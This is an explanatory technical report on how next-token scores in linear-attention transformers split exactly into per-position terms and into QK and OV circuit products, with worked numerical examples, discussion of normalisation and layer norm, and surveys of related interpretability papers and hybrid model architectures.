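# How next-token scores in linear-attention transformers split into contributions from positions and groups of parameters

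## What is a linear-attention transformer, and what are its scores?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, such as a text, by repeatedly passing information between its positions. Most current language models are transformers. They pass this information through attention, which compares each position with the earlier ones and takes in more from those that match. Standard attention uses a function called the softmax to turn the results of the comparison into positive weights that add up to one. A linear-attention transformer omits the softmax. Engineers made this change to process long texts with less computation, but it also simplifies the mathematics. In a model with one attention layer, the score that determines the probability of a given next word is an exact sum, with a separate term for each position in the text so far.

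### From text to next-token scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, some of them padding. An embedding matrix $W_E$ holds one vector for each token, and the model first looks up the vector of every token in the text. In Qwen3.8-27B these vectors have 5,120 entries.

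Each position's vector then passes through the layers. Each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. Because layers only add to it, the residual stream after the last layer is the token's embedding plus the outputs of all the layers.

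To predict the next token, the model multiplies the final vector at the current position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number called its logit. A softmax then converts the logits into next-token probabilities. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If one token's logit is 1 higher than another's, it is about 2.7 times as likely.

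Without any layers, a transformer's logits are the product $W_U W_E$ applied to the current token, so the model can at best learn which token tends to follow which. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Barack", which "Obama" often follows. Using earlier words requires attention, the only part of a transformer that moves information from one position to another. The other common type of layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs, biases and layer normalisation (a rescaling of the vector before each layer) out of most of their analysis, and the algebra is easiest to follow with the same omissions.

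### Attention with and without the softmax

An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head has four matrices of its own. Three of them turn the residual stream $x_i$ at a position $i$ into shorter vectors, often with 64 or 128 entries:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

These are the query, the key and the value. The head compares the query of the current position $t$ with the key of each position $i$ up to and including $t$, by taking their dot product $q_t \cdot k_i$. The value is what position $i$ contributes if the two match. In softmax attention the head's result is

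$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}$$

Implementations also divide each dot product by the square root of the key's dimension, a constant that $W_Q$ can absorb. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, maps $o_t$ back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer sums its heads' outputs.

Now remove the exponential and the denominator. What remains is

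$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

and this is linear attention in its plain form. Since $(q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i$ is the same vector as $(v_i k_i^\top)\, q_t$, the query can move outside the sum:

$$o_t = \Big(\sum_{i \le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big) q_t = S_t\, q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad S_0 = 0$$

The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ of the matrix $v_i k_i^\top$ is entry $a$ of the value times entry $b$ of the key. The state of the head, $S_t$, is the running total of these matrices. Its size does not depend on the length of the text. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (Nazari and Rusch, 2026) starts from the same two equations.

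A case with two positions shows that both routes lead to the same place. Let $k_1 = (1,0)$, $v_1 = (0,2)$, $k_2 = (1,1)$, $v_2 = (4,0)$ and $q_2 = (3,-1)$. The dot products of the query with the two keys are 3 and 2, so the sum over positions is $3\,(0,2) + 2\,(4,0) = (8,6)$. The state is

$$S_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 4 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $S_2 q_2$ is again $(8,6)$. Softmax attention would turn the same dot products, 3 and 2, into weights of about 0.73 and 0.27.

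Suppose the text had one more position, whose key also had a dot product of 3 with this query. Under softmax attention, the weight on position 1 would drop from 0.73 to 0.42, because all positions share one denominator. In linear attention, it would stay at 3, because the weight on a position depends only on that position's key and the current query. This makes a sum over positions much easier to interpret. However, the weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so they are not shares of a total.

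Linear attention saves time and memory compared with softmax attention. Softmax attention compares every position with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length, and the model has to keep all past keys and values in the KV cache. Linear attention does a fixed amount of work per token. The layer sizes Qwen lists for Qwen3.8-27B, which has layers of both types, illustrate the difference. Each linear-attention layer, which is more elaborate than the plain kind, has 48 states of 128 by 128 entries, or 786,432 numbers, however long the text is. Each softmax layer adds 2,048 numbers to its cache for every token, so its cache exceeds the linear layer's states after 384 tokens and holds about 537 million numbers at the model's native limit of 262,144 tokens.

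### Where the idea comes from

The name and the efficiency argument go back to Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*. They did not drop the softmax outright. They replaced the exponential of the dot product by $\phi(q_t) \cdot \phi(k_i)$, where $\phi$ is a feature map, a function that turns each query and key into a vector with positive entries, and they kept a denominator:

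$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i \le t} \big(\phi(q_t) \cdot \phi(k_i)\big)\, v_i}{\sum_{j \le t} \phi(q_t) \cdot \phi(k_j)}$$

The same regrouping works, with a second running total for the denominator. No finite feature map reproduces the exponential exactly, so this model differs from a softmax transformer and must be trained separately. In tests on image generation and speech recognition, its quality came close to that of softmax models, and it produced output up to 4,000 times faster on very long sequences. But the denominator makes interpretation harder, because each position's contribution again depends on the other positions, as it does with softmax. Most later designs drop the denominator, and in this report unqualified "linear attention" means the version with neither feature map nor denominator.

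*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) points out that the state update dates from the early 1990s, when Schmidhuber trained one network to change the weights of another while it ran, by adding outer products of two vectors to its weight matrix. In this picture, the trained matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are slow weights, which stay fixed after training, and the state $S_t$ is a set of fast weights, which change with each token. A linear-attention head is therefore also a small linear network that takes the query as input and whose weights store information about the text so far.

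That record has limited capacity. A query retrieves one stored value cleanly only if that value's key is orthogonal to all the others, and Schlag and colleagues point out that a 128-dimensional space holds at most 128 orthogonal keys. Beyond that, retrieval mixes values. This already happens in the two-position example, where querying the state with $k_1$ returns $(4,2)$ instead of the stored $(0,2)$, because $k_2$ overlaps with $k_1$. In *Linear Attention Architectures*, Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues (2026) regard this interference as the main failing of the plain version, which cannot forget anything and has no softmax to sharpen the choice between similar keys. Trained models do not necessarily use all their capacity, however. Nazari and Rusch could often remove about half of the key and query channels from pretrained models, which halved the state, with only modest damage to the models'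 predictions.

### Two things called "score"

The word "score" has two meanings in writing about transformers. An attention score is the dot product $q_t \cdot k_i$, before any normalisation, and measures how well a query matches a key. Each head has one for every pair of positions. A next-token score is the logit the model computes for each candidate token, which measures how strongly the model favours that token as the continuation.

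A high attention score does not necessarily raise a particular candidate's next-token score. It means that the value at that position is multiplied by a large factor, called the attention weight, and the value may raise the candidate's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. The attention weight equals the attention score in plain linear attention and is the normalised exponential $a_{t,i}$ in softmax attention. In the example, position 1 has an attention score of 3 under both schemes, but its attention weight is 3 in linear attention and 0.73 in softmax attention.

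### Why anyone takes scores apart

The main reason to split the scores is to find out how a model arrives at its output. Elhage and colleagues compare this task to recovering readable source code from a program's compiled binary. We can inspect all of a model's weights, but we can't understand what a matrix of several million numbers does just by reading it. The next-token score is a good place to start because the model affects its prediction only through this score. If the score splits into parts that each belong to a known position and a known set of weights, we can investigate why the model favoured a word by examining particular numbers. Elhage and colleagues hoped that such work would eventually help to explain safety problems in current models and anticipate those in stronger ones. They called their own steps very preliminary, and studied softmax models with at most two layers.

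In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much each head contributed to the logit of the correct answer when a model had to find a fact in a long text. In any one layer, a few heads made most of the contribution and many made almost none. They then built a model that keeps softmax attention only in the heads they identified as critical for retrieval and uses linear attention in the rest. With softmax in one head out of eight, it matched the long-text performance of a design that uses softmax in all heads of one layer out of four.

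### Linear attention in current models

For several years linear attention was mostly a research topic because early versions lost too much accuracy. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) reported a 48-billion-parameter model, with mostly linear-attention layers, that beat a softmax model trained with the same recipe. Kimi Linear's model also cut the KV cache by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

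By late 2026, some of the largest open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) are hybrids that alternate softmax layers with longer runs of linear-attention layers. The linear layers are mostly of two related types, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. The Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI lists 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers and 24 softmax layers for its K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open models, K3's November 2026 successor, K3.1 Pro, keeps the 69 linear layers and restricts the other 24 to a selection of past tokens. Qwen3.8-27B has 48 Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 softmax layers. A model from October in the Ling series, with 560 billion parameters, has a higher proportion of linear layers, 63 to 9. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* describes a smaller open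 model for researchers to study, which has 7 billion parameters and uses Gated DeltaNet layers.

The softmax layers are there because a fixed-size state is bad at exact recall over long distances. In Nazari and Rusch's tests on long texts, models with only recurrent layers struggled to retrieve details, while a hybrid from the Qwen series could still retrieve them. Not all developers have adopted linear attention. According to Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, 34 of the 45 layers in GLM-5.3-Flash, from August 2026, use Kimi Delta Attention. The larger GLM-5.4, which followed in November, has no such layers and instead uses softmax attention over selected tokens, as do recent large models from Tencent and Mistral.

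Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention both modify the plain update $S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$ by letting old contents of the state fade and partly overwriting them. The weight on a position therefore also depends on the tokens after it.

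## How does a next-token score split into one term per position?

If nothing in the state fades or gets overwritten, the score of any candidate token is a sum with one term per position.

### The identity for one layer

Take a model with a single linear-attention layer, a residual connection around it and no MLP. Write $x_t$ for the embedding of the current token and $u_c$ for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to a candidate token $c$. Each head $h$ adds its output $W_O^h o_t^h$ to $x_t$, and the logit of $c$ is the dot product of $u_c$ with the result:

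$$s_c = u_c \cdot \Big(x_t + \sum_h W_O^h\, o_t^h\Big)$$

Now replace $o_t^h$ by the linear-attention sum and multiply out:

$$s_c = u_c \cdot x_t + \sum_h \sum_{i \le t} \big(q_t^h \cdot k_i^h\big)\,\big(u_c \cdot W_O^h v_i^h\big)$$

The derivation uses only the rule that a dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products, so the two sides are exactly equal. Software usually stacks the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. As Elhage and colleagues point out, you get the same answer if you split that matrix into one block per head, multiply each head's result by its block, and add the products.

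The first term, $u_c \cdot x_t$, is the score a model without layers would give, and it depends only on the current token. Every other term belongs to one head and one position, and is the product of an attention score and a value effect. The attention score, $q_t \cdot k_i$, is the same for every candidate. The value effect, $u_c \cdot W_O v_i$, is the amount by which position $i$ would change the score of $c$ if its attention weight were 1. It does not depend on the query, so it is the same for every later token that attends to position $i$.

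With eight heads and 1,000 tokens of text, each candidate's score has 8,001 terms. Adding the heads' terms at each position leaves one number per position, plus the first term. The current token contributes twice, through its embedding in the first term and as position $t$ in the sum.

Researchers call this kind of decomposition direct logit attribution. They multiply a component's output by the unembedding matrix to find how much it changes each logit. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) separates a head's direct effect from its indirect effect, which passes through the later layers that read the head's output. A model with one attention layer has no later layers, so its heads have only direct effects. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) applies the method to single positions in softmax models. Its formula also has two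 factors, but uses the softmax weight in place of the dot product.

### A worked example

Suppose the model has one head with two-entry keys, the text has three positions, and the current query is $q = (1,2)$. Let the first term, $u_c \cdot x_t$, be zero.

| Position | Key | Attention score | Value effect on $c$ | Position term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 2 | −1 | −2 |
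| 3 | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Total | | | | −1 |

The score of $c$ is −1. Position 1 raises it by 3, and the other two positions lower it by 2 each.

The running state leads to the same number. The state is a matrix, but for a single candidate only the row vector $u_c^\top W_O S_t$ matters, and this is the sum of the keys, each multiplied by its value effect:

$$3\,(1,0) - 1\,(0,1) + 2\,(1,-1) = (5,-3), \qquad (5,-3)\cdot(1,2) = 5 - 6 = -1$$

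Position 2 matches the query best, but position 1 has the largest term. Positions 2 and 3 lower the score of $c$ by the same amount, although their attention scores have opposite signs. The value at position 3 favours $c$, but its term is negative because the attention score there is negative. If the value effect at position 3 were −2, the two negative factors would multiply to +2 and the total would be 3. A linear-attention head can therefore raise a candidate's score through a negative attention score at a position whose value opposes that candidate. This is impossible in softmax attention, where all weights are positive, so each term has the same sign as its value effect.

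### Why attention weights alone mislead

Many studies of transformers have used attention weights to identify which words a model relied on. These weights are only the first factor of each term and leave out the second, the value effect. Gema and colleagues give an example in which a model has to infer the answer "Yuki" from a sentence about someone living near the Eiffel Tower. One head puts a weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" and adds about 0 to the logit of "Yuki". Another head puts a weight of only 0.08 there and adds 1.3, so its value effect must be about 16.

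Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length (norm) of the vector $W_O v_i$ that it scales, a simple correction that later work calls value-weighted attention. They applied this to BERT, an older language model that reads a whole passage at once, on 992 sequences from Wikipedia. The special tokens that mark the start of the input and the end of each paragraph received large attention weights, as did periods and commas, but their vectors were short, so they contributed little. For the end-of-paragraph token, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Kobayashi and colleagues interpret this to mean that a head attends to such a token when there is nothing to fetch. Softmax weights must add up to one, so even then the head must give weight to some position.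 A plain linear head could give every position an attention score near zero.

A vector's length has no sign and is the same for every candidate token, so Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction. Their measure multiplies the attention weight by the value vector's length relative to the layer's output, and by the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. They tested it by removing the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Raw attention weights gave the worst rankings, adding length improved them, and adding direction brought the largest gain. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained 45% of the variance in the contributions of tokens after the first, and weights and direction together explained 83%. Their measure uses the direction of the layer's own output, whereas the position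 term uses the direction of one candidate token, which we need to explain a particular prediction.

The first token of a text is an extreme case. It often serves as an attention sink, a position that receives a lot of attention but carries little meaning, and Cunningham and Cirone left sinks out of their main removal tests. For first tokens, attention weights explained only 8% of the variance. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in several families of vision-language models, sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's length, and removing them hardly changed its direction. In the sliding-window layers of Gemma-4, however, the sinks had values of ordinary size, and removing them changed the output's direction sharply. Sinks therefore can't be safely discounted without checking their values.

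Even a short value vector can affect a model's predictions. As Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model's predictions became steadily worse. They attribute this to the value pointing away from most of the others and cancelling the drift that accumulates from many small attention weights. However, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) concludes, from setting the first token's value to zero in heads that put more than 75% of their attention on that token, that the value carries no useful information there. The two results may be compatible, since Cunningham and Cirone found the strongest cancellation in heads where the first token receives well under 100% of the attention.

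Trained models also contain strong matches with negative value effects, like position 2 in the example. In a transformer trained on Sudoku, *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found heads that attend to the digits already placed in a column and lower the logits of those digits for the column's other cells. From the attention pattern alone, these heads could be mistaken for ones that copy the digits. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes two heads in GPT-2 Small that attend to names and lower the logits of those names.

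Gema and colleagues tested whether the value effect helps find the heads that matter. For each head, they added up the position terms from the passage with the relevant fact and subtracted the average contribution of an equally long stretch elsewhere in the text. They then disabled the 50 top-ranked heads in Qwen3-8B by replacing their queries with an average query. On questions that the model cannot answer by copying, a measure of overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.401 to 0. Disabling 50 heads chosen by the best existing attention-based method lowered it only to 0.292. Making the same comparison between passages with attention weights alone lowered it to 0.148, so much of the gap between the two methods came from that comparison. Across six models, using the value effect clearly improved the choice of heads in three and made little difference in two. In the sixth, Gemma-3-27B, attention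 weights alone did better once the researchers disabled 20 or more heads.

### The state keeps only the total

Different texts can produce the same vector $(5,-3)$, so we cannot tell from the vector alone which positions produced it. For example, a text with two positions, keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and value effects 5 and −3 also produces this vector. It therefore gives $c$ the same score for every query, but for $q = (1,2)$ its terms are 5 and −6 instead of 3, −2 and −2. If two positions have the same key and opposite value effects, their contributions to the vector cancel.

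Computing the separate terms requires the key and value of every position, either stored during the run or recomputed afterwards. For a head with 128-entry keys and values, that is 256 numbers per position. The head's state has 16,384 entries, so after 64 positions the keys and values take up more memory than the state. Splitting a score therefore loses linear attention's memory saving, but only for the texts under study. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026) does the corresponding step for Mamba-2, a related type of recurrent layer, by substituting the update rule into itself until the output is a weighted combination of all past inputs.

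### What a normaliser changes

When the weights share a denominator, as in softmax attention or the original linear attention of Katharopoulos and colleagues, the products of weight and value effect still add up to the score, but they are no longer independent of each other.

In the example, a softmax turns the attention scores 1, 2 and −1 into weights of about 0.26, 0.71 and 0.04. The terms become 0.78, −0.71 and 0.07, and the total changes from −1 to 0.14. If we add a fourth position with an attention score of 2 and a value effect of 0, its own term is 0, but the other terms shrink to 0.46, −0.41 and 0.04.

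*DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for attributing a language model's outputs to its inputs, includes an exact formula for this coupling. Let the attention scores change by $\Delta z_i$ while the set of positions stays the same. The softmax weights then change by

$$\Delta a_i = \ell_i \Big(\Delta z_i - \frac{\sum_j \ell_j\, \Delta z_j}{\sum_j \ell_j}\Big)$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logarithmic mean of the old and new weights of position $i$, a kind of average that lies between the two. The fraction is an average change over all positions. A position whose own attention score stays the same therefore still loses weight when the scores of others rise. For plain linear attention, the formula reduces to $\Delta a_i = \Delta z_i$.

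### What layer normalisation changes

Most transformers also apply layer normalisation just before the unembedding. The common versions divide the final vector by its standard deviation or by its root mean square, and then multiply each entry by a learned constant. (A layer norm before the attention layer does not disturb the one-layer identity, because it works on each position separately and only changes the vectors from which the layer computes its queries, keys and values.)

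The usual remedy is to record the divisor during the run and treat it as a constant. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, build the recorded divisor and the learned constants into the candidate's direction $u_c$. The terms then add up exactly again for that run. If the divisor in the example were 2, the terms would be 1.5, −1 and −1, with a total of −0.5. Sharing a divisor doesn't change the order of the terms within one prediction, but Gema and colleagues note that the divisor varies between predictions, which affects comparisons of the terms' sizes.

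The divisor depends on everything in the final vector, so removing one component changes the scale of all the others. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this effect for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small. They compared each head's contribution under a fixed divisor with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and recomputed the divisor. On average, the two differed by 49% of the size of the true change. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to work without layer normalisation, which reduced the difference to zero. Removing layer normalisation lowered accuracy only slightly, even in the largest GPT-2 model, but the resulting models were overconfident.

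### Why differences between logits are the safer target

People usually care about a prediction's probabilities, which do not split into position terms. Suppose the vocabulary in the example contains only $c$ and one other token, $d$, and the three positions have value effects of 1, 1 and 2 on $d$. The position terms for $d$ are then 1, 2 and −2, which add up to a score of 1.

Without any position terms, $c$ and $d$ would each have a probability of 0.5. The terms from position 1 alone would raise the probability of $c$ to 0.88, and those from position 2 alone would lower it to 0.02. Position 3 alone would change nothing. These changes add up to −0.10, but the actual probability of $c$ is 0.12, a change of −0.38. In *TPA* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations, the changes in probability from single attention heads likewise do not add up to the change from the whole layer, so the method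 divides up logits instead.

A single logit has a weakness of its own. Because only differences between logits affect the probabilities, a position that raises $c$ by 3 has no effect on the prediction if it raises every other token by 3 as well. The difference between two logits avoids this problem, and it still splits exactly:

$$s_c - s_d = (u_c - u_d)\cdot x_t + \sum_h \sum_{i \le t} \big(q_t^h \cdot k_i^h\big)\,\big((u_c - u_d) \cdot W_O^h v_i^h\big)$$

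In the example, the terms of the difference are 2, −4 and 0. They sum to −2, so $c$ is about 0.14 times as likely as $d$. Position 3 contributes 0 because it lowers both scores by 2. Position 2 has a larger effect on the difference than on the score of $c$ alone, because it lowers $c$ and also raises $d$. A method that splits only the score of $c$ misses the increase in $d$. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which attributes logits and stops before the final softmax, acknowledges that its method misses mechanisms that work by suppression, such as the two heads in GPT-2 Small that lower the scores of names.

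The choice of rival determines what the terms explain. In one example, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) examines why a model continues "A report about the Impressionists" with "has" rather than "have". This comparison isolates grammatical number, because whatever makes a verb likely raises both logits. *Interpretability in the Wild* compares two names. In a text where Alice and Bob go to a shop and Bob gives a drink to someone, the model should name Alice, and the difference between the logits of "Alice" and "Bob" measures how strongly it favors her name. But a position that makes any name more likely raises both logits, so its contribution may cancel in the difference. When no single rival stands out, Chen and colleagues compare the candidate with the average over the whole vocabulary by subtracting the mean of all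 the unembedding rows from $u_c$.

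## Why group the weights into query-key and output-value products?

A position term is an attention score times a value effect, and each of these depends on two of the head's four matrices. Written out for the current position $t$ and a position $i$, they are

$$q_t \cdot k_i = x_t^\top \big(W_Q^\top W_K\big)\, x_i, \qquad u_c \cdot W_O v_i = u_c^\top \big(W_O W_V\big)\, x_i$$

so the matrices only ever act in pairs. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ is the head's QK circuit, which determines how strongly positions match. The product $W_O W_V$ is its OV circuit, which determines what a matched position contributes. Both names come from Elhage and colleagues.

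Software keeps the factors separate because this takes much less memory and computation. In a model with a residual stream of 5,120 entries and 128-entry keys, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together have 1.3 million entries, while their product has 26 million. The products are better for understanding the model, however, because the individual matrices are partly arbitrary.

### Different matrices, same model

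Take any invertible matrix $M$ with as many rows and columns as a key has entries. Replace $W_Q$ by $M W_Q$ and $W_K$ by $M^{-\top} W_K$, the inverse transpose of $M$ times $W_K$. Every query and key changes, but no attention score does:

$$(M q)\cdot(M^{-\top} k) = q^\top M^\top M^{-\top} k = q \cdot k$$

In the earlier example with two positions, the query was $(3,-1)$, the keys were $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the attention scores were 3 and 2. With

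$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

the query becomes $(2,-1)$ and the keys become $(1,-1)$ and $(1,0)$. The attention scores are still 3 and 2. But the second entry of the key, which used to be 0 at position 1 and 1 at position 2, is now −1 and 0. If we had found a meaning for that entry, it would have applied to only one of infinitely many equivalent sets of weights.

Replacing $W_V$ by $N W_V$ and $W_O$ by $W_O N^{-1}$, for any invertible $N$ of the right size, also leaves the head's output unchanged. Neither this change nor the corresponding change to $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affects $W_Q^\top W_K$ or $W_O W_V$.

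The products also keep everything the model uses. Henry, Marchetti and Kohn (2024) proved in *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* that if two pairs of query and key matrices have the same product, and its rank is as high as the head's size allows, then an invertible matrix turns one pair into the other. So for a head with 128-entry keys, 16,384 degrees of freedom in the query and key matrices have no effect on the model, and neither do the same number in the value and output matrices.

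Real architectures allow only some of these changes. Many models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have separate queries but share their keys and values. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, proved that the heads in such a group must all use the same $M$ and the same $N$. They also proved that, for softmax attention, every other small change to the weights alters the layer's function, provided the matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same QK product. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) explains that biases must change along with their matrices. Rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, allow only those $M$ that commute with the rotations. They don't restrict $N$, because values enter after the model has computed the attention weights.

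### The sign of an attention score

In plain linear attention, we can also multiply the QK product by any nonzero number and divide the OV product by the same number without changing any position term. Henry and colleagues proved that for a single head this is the only remaining freedom, apart from some exceptional cases.

The number can be negative. In the earlier example with three positions, the attention scores were 1, 2 and −1 and the value effects were 3, −1 and 2. Multiplying both by −1 gives attention scores of −1, −2 and 1 and value effects of −3, 1 and −2, but the position terms are still 3, −2 and −2. Position 3 has changed from a mismatch whose value favours the candidate to a match whose value opposes it. Both descriptions fit the same model, so the sign of an attention score means nothing by itself. We also can't compare the sizes of attention scores between heads. The ratios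 within one head are meaningful, though, because they are the same in both versions. Position 2 has twice the attention score of position 1, and position 3 has the opposite sign to both.

One exceptional case is a head whose keys and values are single numbers. Each position then contributes its key times its value, and swapping the two changes nothing, so even the distinction between matching and contributing is arbitrary in such a head.

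Softmax attention removes the freedom of scale and sign, because doubling all attention scores makes the attention weights more unequal. Henry and colleagues proved that the function of a single softmax layer almost always determines both products. But adding the same constant to all of one query's attention scores leaves the output of softmax attention unchanged, while it changes the output of plain linear attention. The scores of different queries are therefore hard to compare in a softmax model, and Elhage and colleagues found no clear solution to this problem.

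### From matrices to tables of tokens

The products still act on vectors whose entries have no obvious meaning. In a one-layer model we can go further and multiply them by the embeddings. Suppose the model has no position information, so that the vector at each position is just the embedding $e_a$ of its token $a$. For a source token $a$ earlier in the text, a current token $b$ and a candidate $c$, define

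$$\mathrm{QK}^h(b,a) = e_b^\top W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h\, e_a, \qquad \mathrm{OV}^h(c,a) = u_c^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, e_a$$

$$T(a,b,c) = \sum_h \mathrm{QK}^h(b,a)\; \mathrm{OV}^h(c,a)$$

$T(a,b,c)$ is the amount that one occurrence of $a$ adds to the score of $c$ when the current token is $b$. If $n_a$ is the number of times $a$ has occurred so far, counting the current position, then the whole score is

$$s_c = u_c \cdot e_b + \sum_a n_a\, T(a,b,c)$$

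The first part, the bigram term, is the score the model would give without any layers. The rest is a sum of table entries weighted by counts. None of the weight changes described above affects $T$.

Because only counts matter, this model gives the same predictions after "the dog bit the man and the" as after "the man bit the dog and the". It also cannot learn some simple rules, such as the one in the earlier task with Alice and Bob, where the model has to name the person the text mentions once, not the one it mentions twice. Suppose each occurrence of a name adds $D$ to that name's own score and $E$ to the score of every other name. The correct name then gets $D + 2E$, the repeated name gets $2D + E$, and a name that does not occur gets $3E$. The correct name scores higher than the repeated name only if $E > D$, and higher than the absent name only if $D > E$, so it cannot score higher than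 both. Treating the names differently does not help, because if such a table worked, averaging it over all ways of swapping the names would produce a working table of this symmetric form.

With position information, a single linear-attention head could solve the problem. It could give the three mentions attention scores of 1, 1 and −2, in that order, and each value could add 1 to its own name's score before being multiplied by the attention score. The third mention always repeats one of the first two, so the correct name gets a score of 1, the repeated name −1 and any other name 0.

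Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer softmax models on a symbolic version of this task. A model with one head gave each of the two names in the text a probability of about 50%. A model with two heads got every sequence right. Its first head's output pointed mostly along the sum of the two names, and its second head's mostly along the correct name minus the repeated one. Softmax weights cannot be negative, so the subtraction had to come from a head's OV circuit.

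### Skip-trigrams and their errors

Elhage and colleagues call a triple of source token, current token and candidate a skip-trigram, because any number of tokens may stand between the source and the current token. In their one-layer softmax models, for example, an earlier "Israel" and a current token "K" raise the score of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset". Other skip-trigrams make up for quirks of the tokenizer. The name "Ralph" is one token after a space but splits into "R" and "alph" after an opening quotation mark. Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier one-token "Ralph" and raise the score of "alph".

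A head cannot choose the entries of its table freely. It has one number for each pair of current and source token and one for each pair of candidate and source token, and every entry is the product of two such numbers. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the problem with the phrases "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Suppose one head has the following values for the source token "keep":

| Current token | Attention score | Term for "mind" (value effect 3) | Term for "bay" (value effect 2) |
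|---|---|---|---|
| in | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| at | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The head raises both correct phrases by 6, but it also raises "keep ... in bay" by 4 and "keep ... at mind" by 9. Other numbers would not remove the error, because in any such table the product of the two correct entries equals the product of the two wrong ones (here $6 \cdot 6 = 4 \cdot 9$). If both correct entries are large, the wrong ones cannot both be small. Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this kind, and they regard their explanation of them as an early example of explaining a model's failure from its weights.

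A second head can correct the error. For example, one head could have attention scores of 1 for both "in" and "at" and value effects of 1 on both "mind" and "bay". Another could have attention scores of 1 for "in" and −1 for "at", and value effects of 1 on "mind" and −1 on "bay". The terms then add up to 2 for each correct phrase and 0 for each wrong one. In general, for a fixed source token, the table of these sums, with a row for each current token and a column for each candidate, has a rank no greater than the number of heads. The bigram term can also help by lowering the score of "mind" after "at", whatever came before.

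Because the terms add up, a single entry may not match any fact that the model has stored. Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, constructs a head that answers six questions about where three people were born and where they live. The input is a name followed by "born_in" or "lives_in", and the head attends equally to both tokens. Its OV table is:

| Source token | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
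| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born_in | 0 | 2 |
| lives_in | 2 | 0 |

With attention scores of 1, "Colin born_in" gives Malaysia 4 and Singapore 2, which is correct because Colin was born in Malaysia. "Astrid born_in" gives Malaysia 0 and Singapore 2, which is also correct. The head gives the right answer to both questions about Astrid, although Astrid's row contains only zeros, because the entries for "born_in" and "lives_in" act as defaults. Bernard's and Colin's entries override these defaults where necessary. Wong concludes that layers may be easier to interpret through circuits than through single weights, but warns that very different circuits can encode the same facts.

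### What trained heads contain

Elhage and colleagues examined the QK and OV tables of their trained one-layer models and found that most heads used much of their capacity for copying. A copying head's OV circuit raises the score of whatever token the head attends to, and its QK circuit directs attention to tokens that could plausibly come next.

The tables are too large to read in full. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one expanded OV matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. With the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B, it would have 62 billion. The tables contain less information than their size suggests, since the table for a head with 64-entry values and 50,000 tokens can be stored as two factors with 6.4 million numbers in total. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression, because the algorithm is understood but nobody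 could hold all its coefficients in mind.

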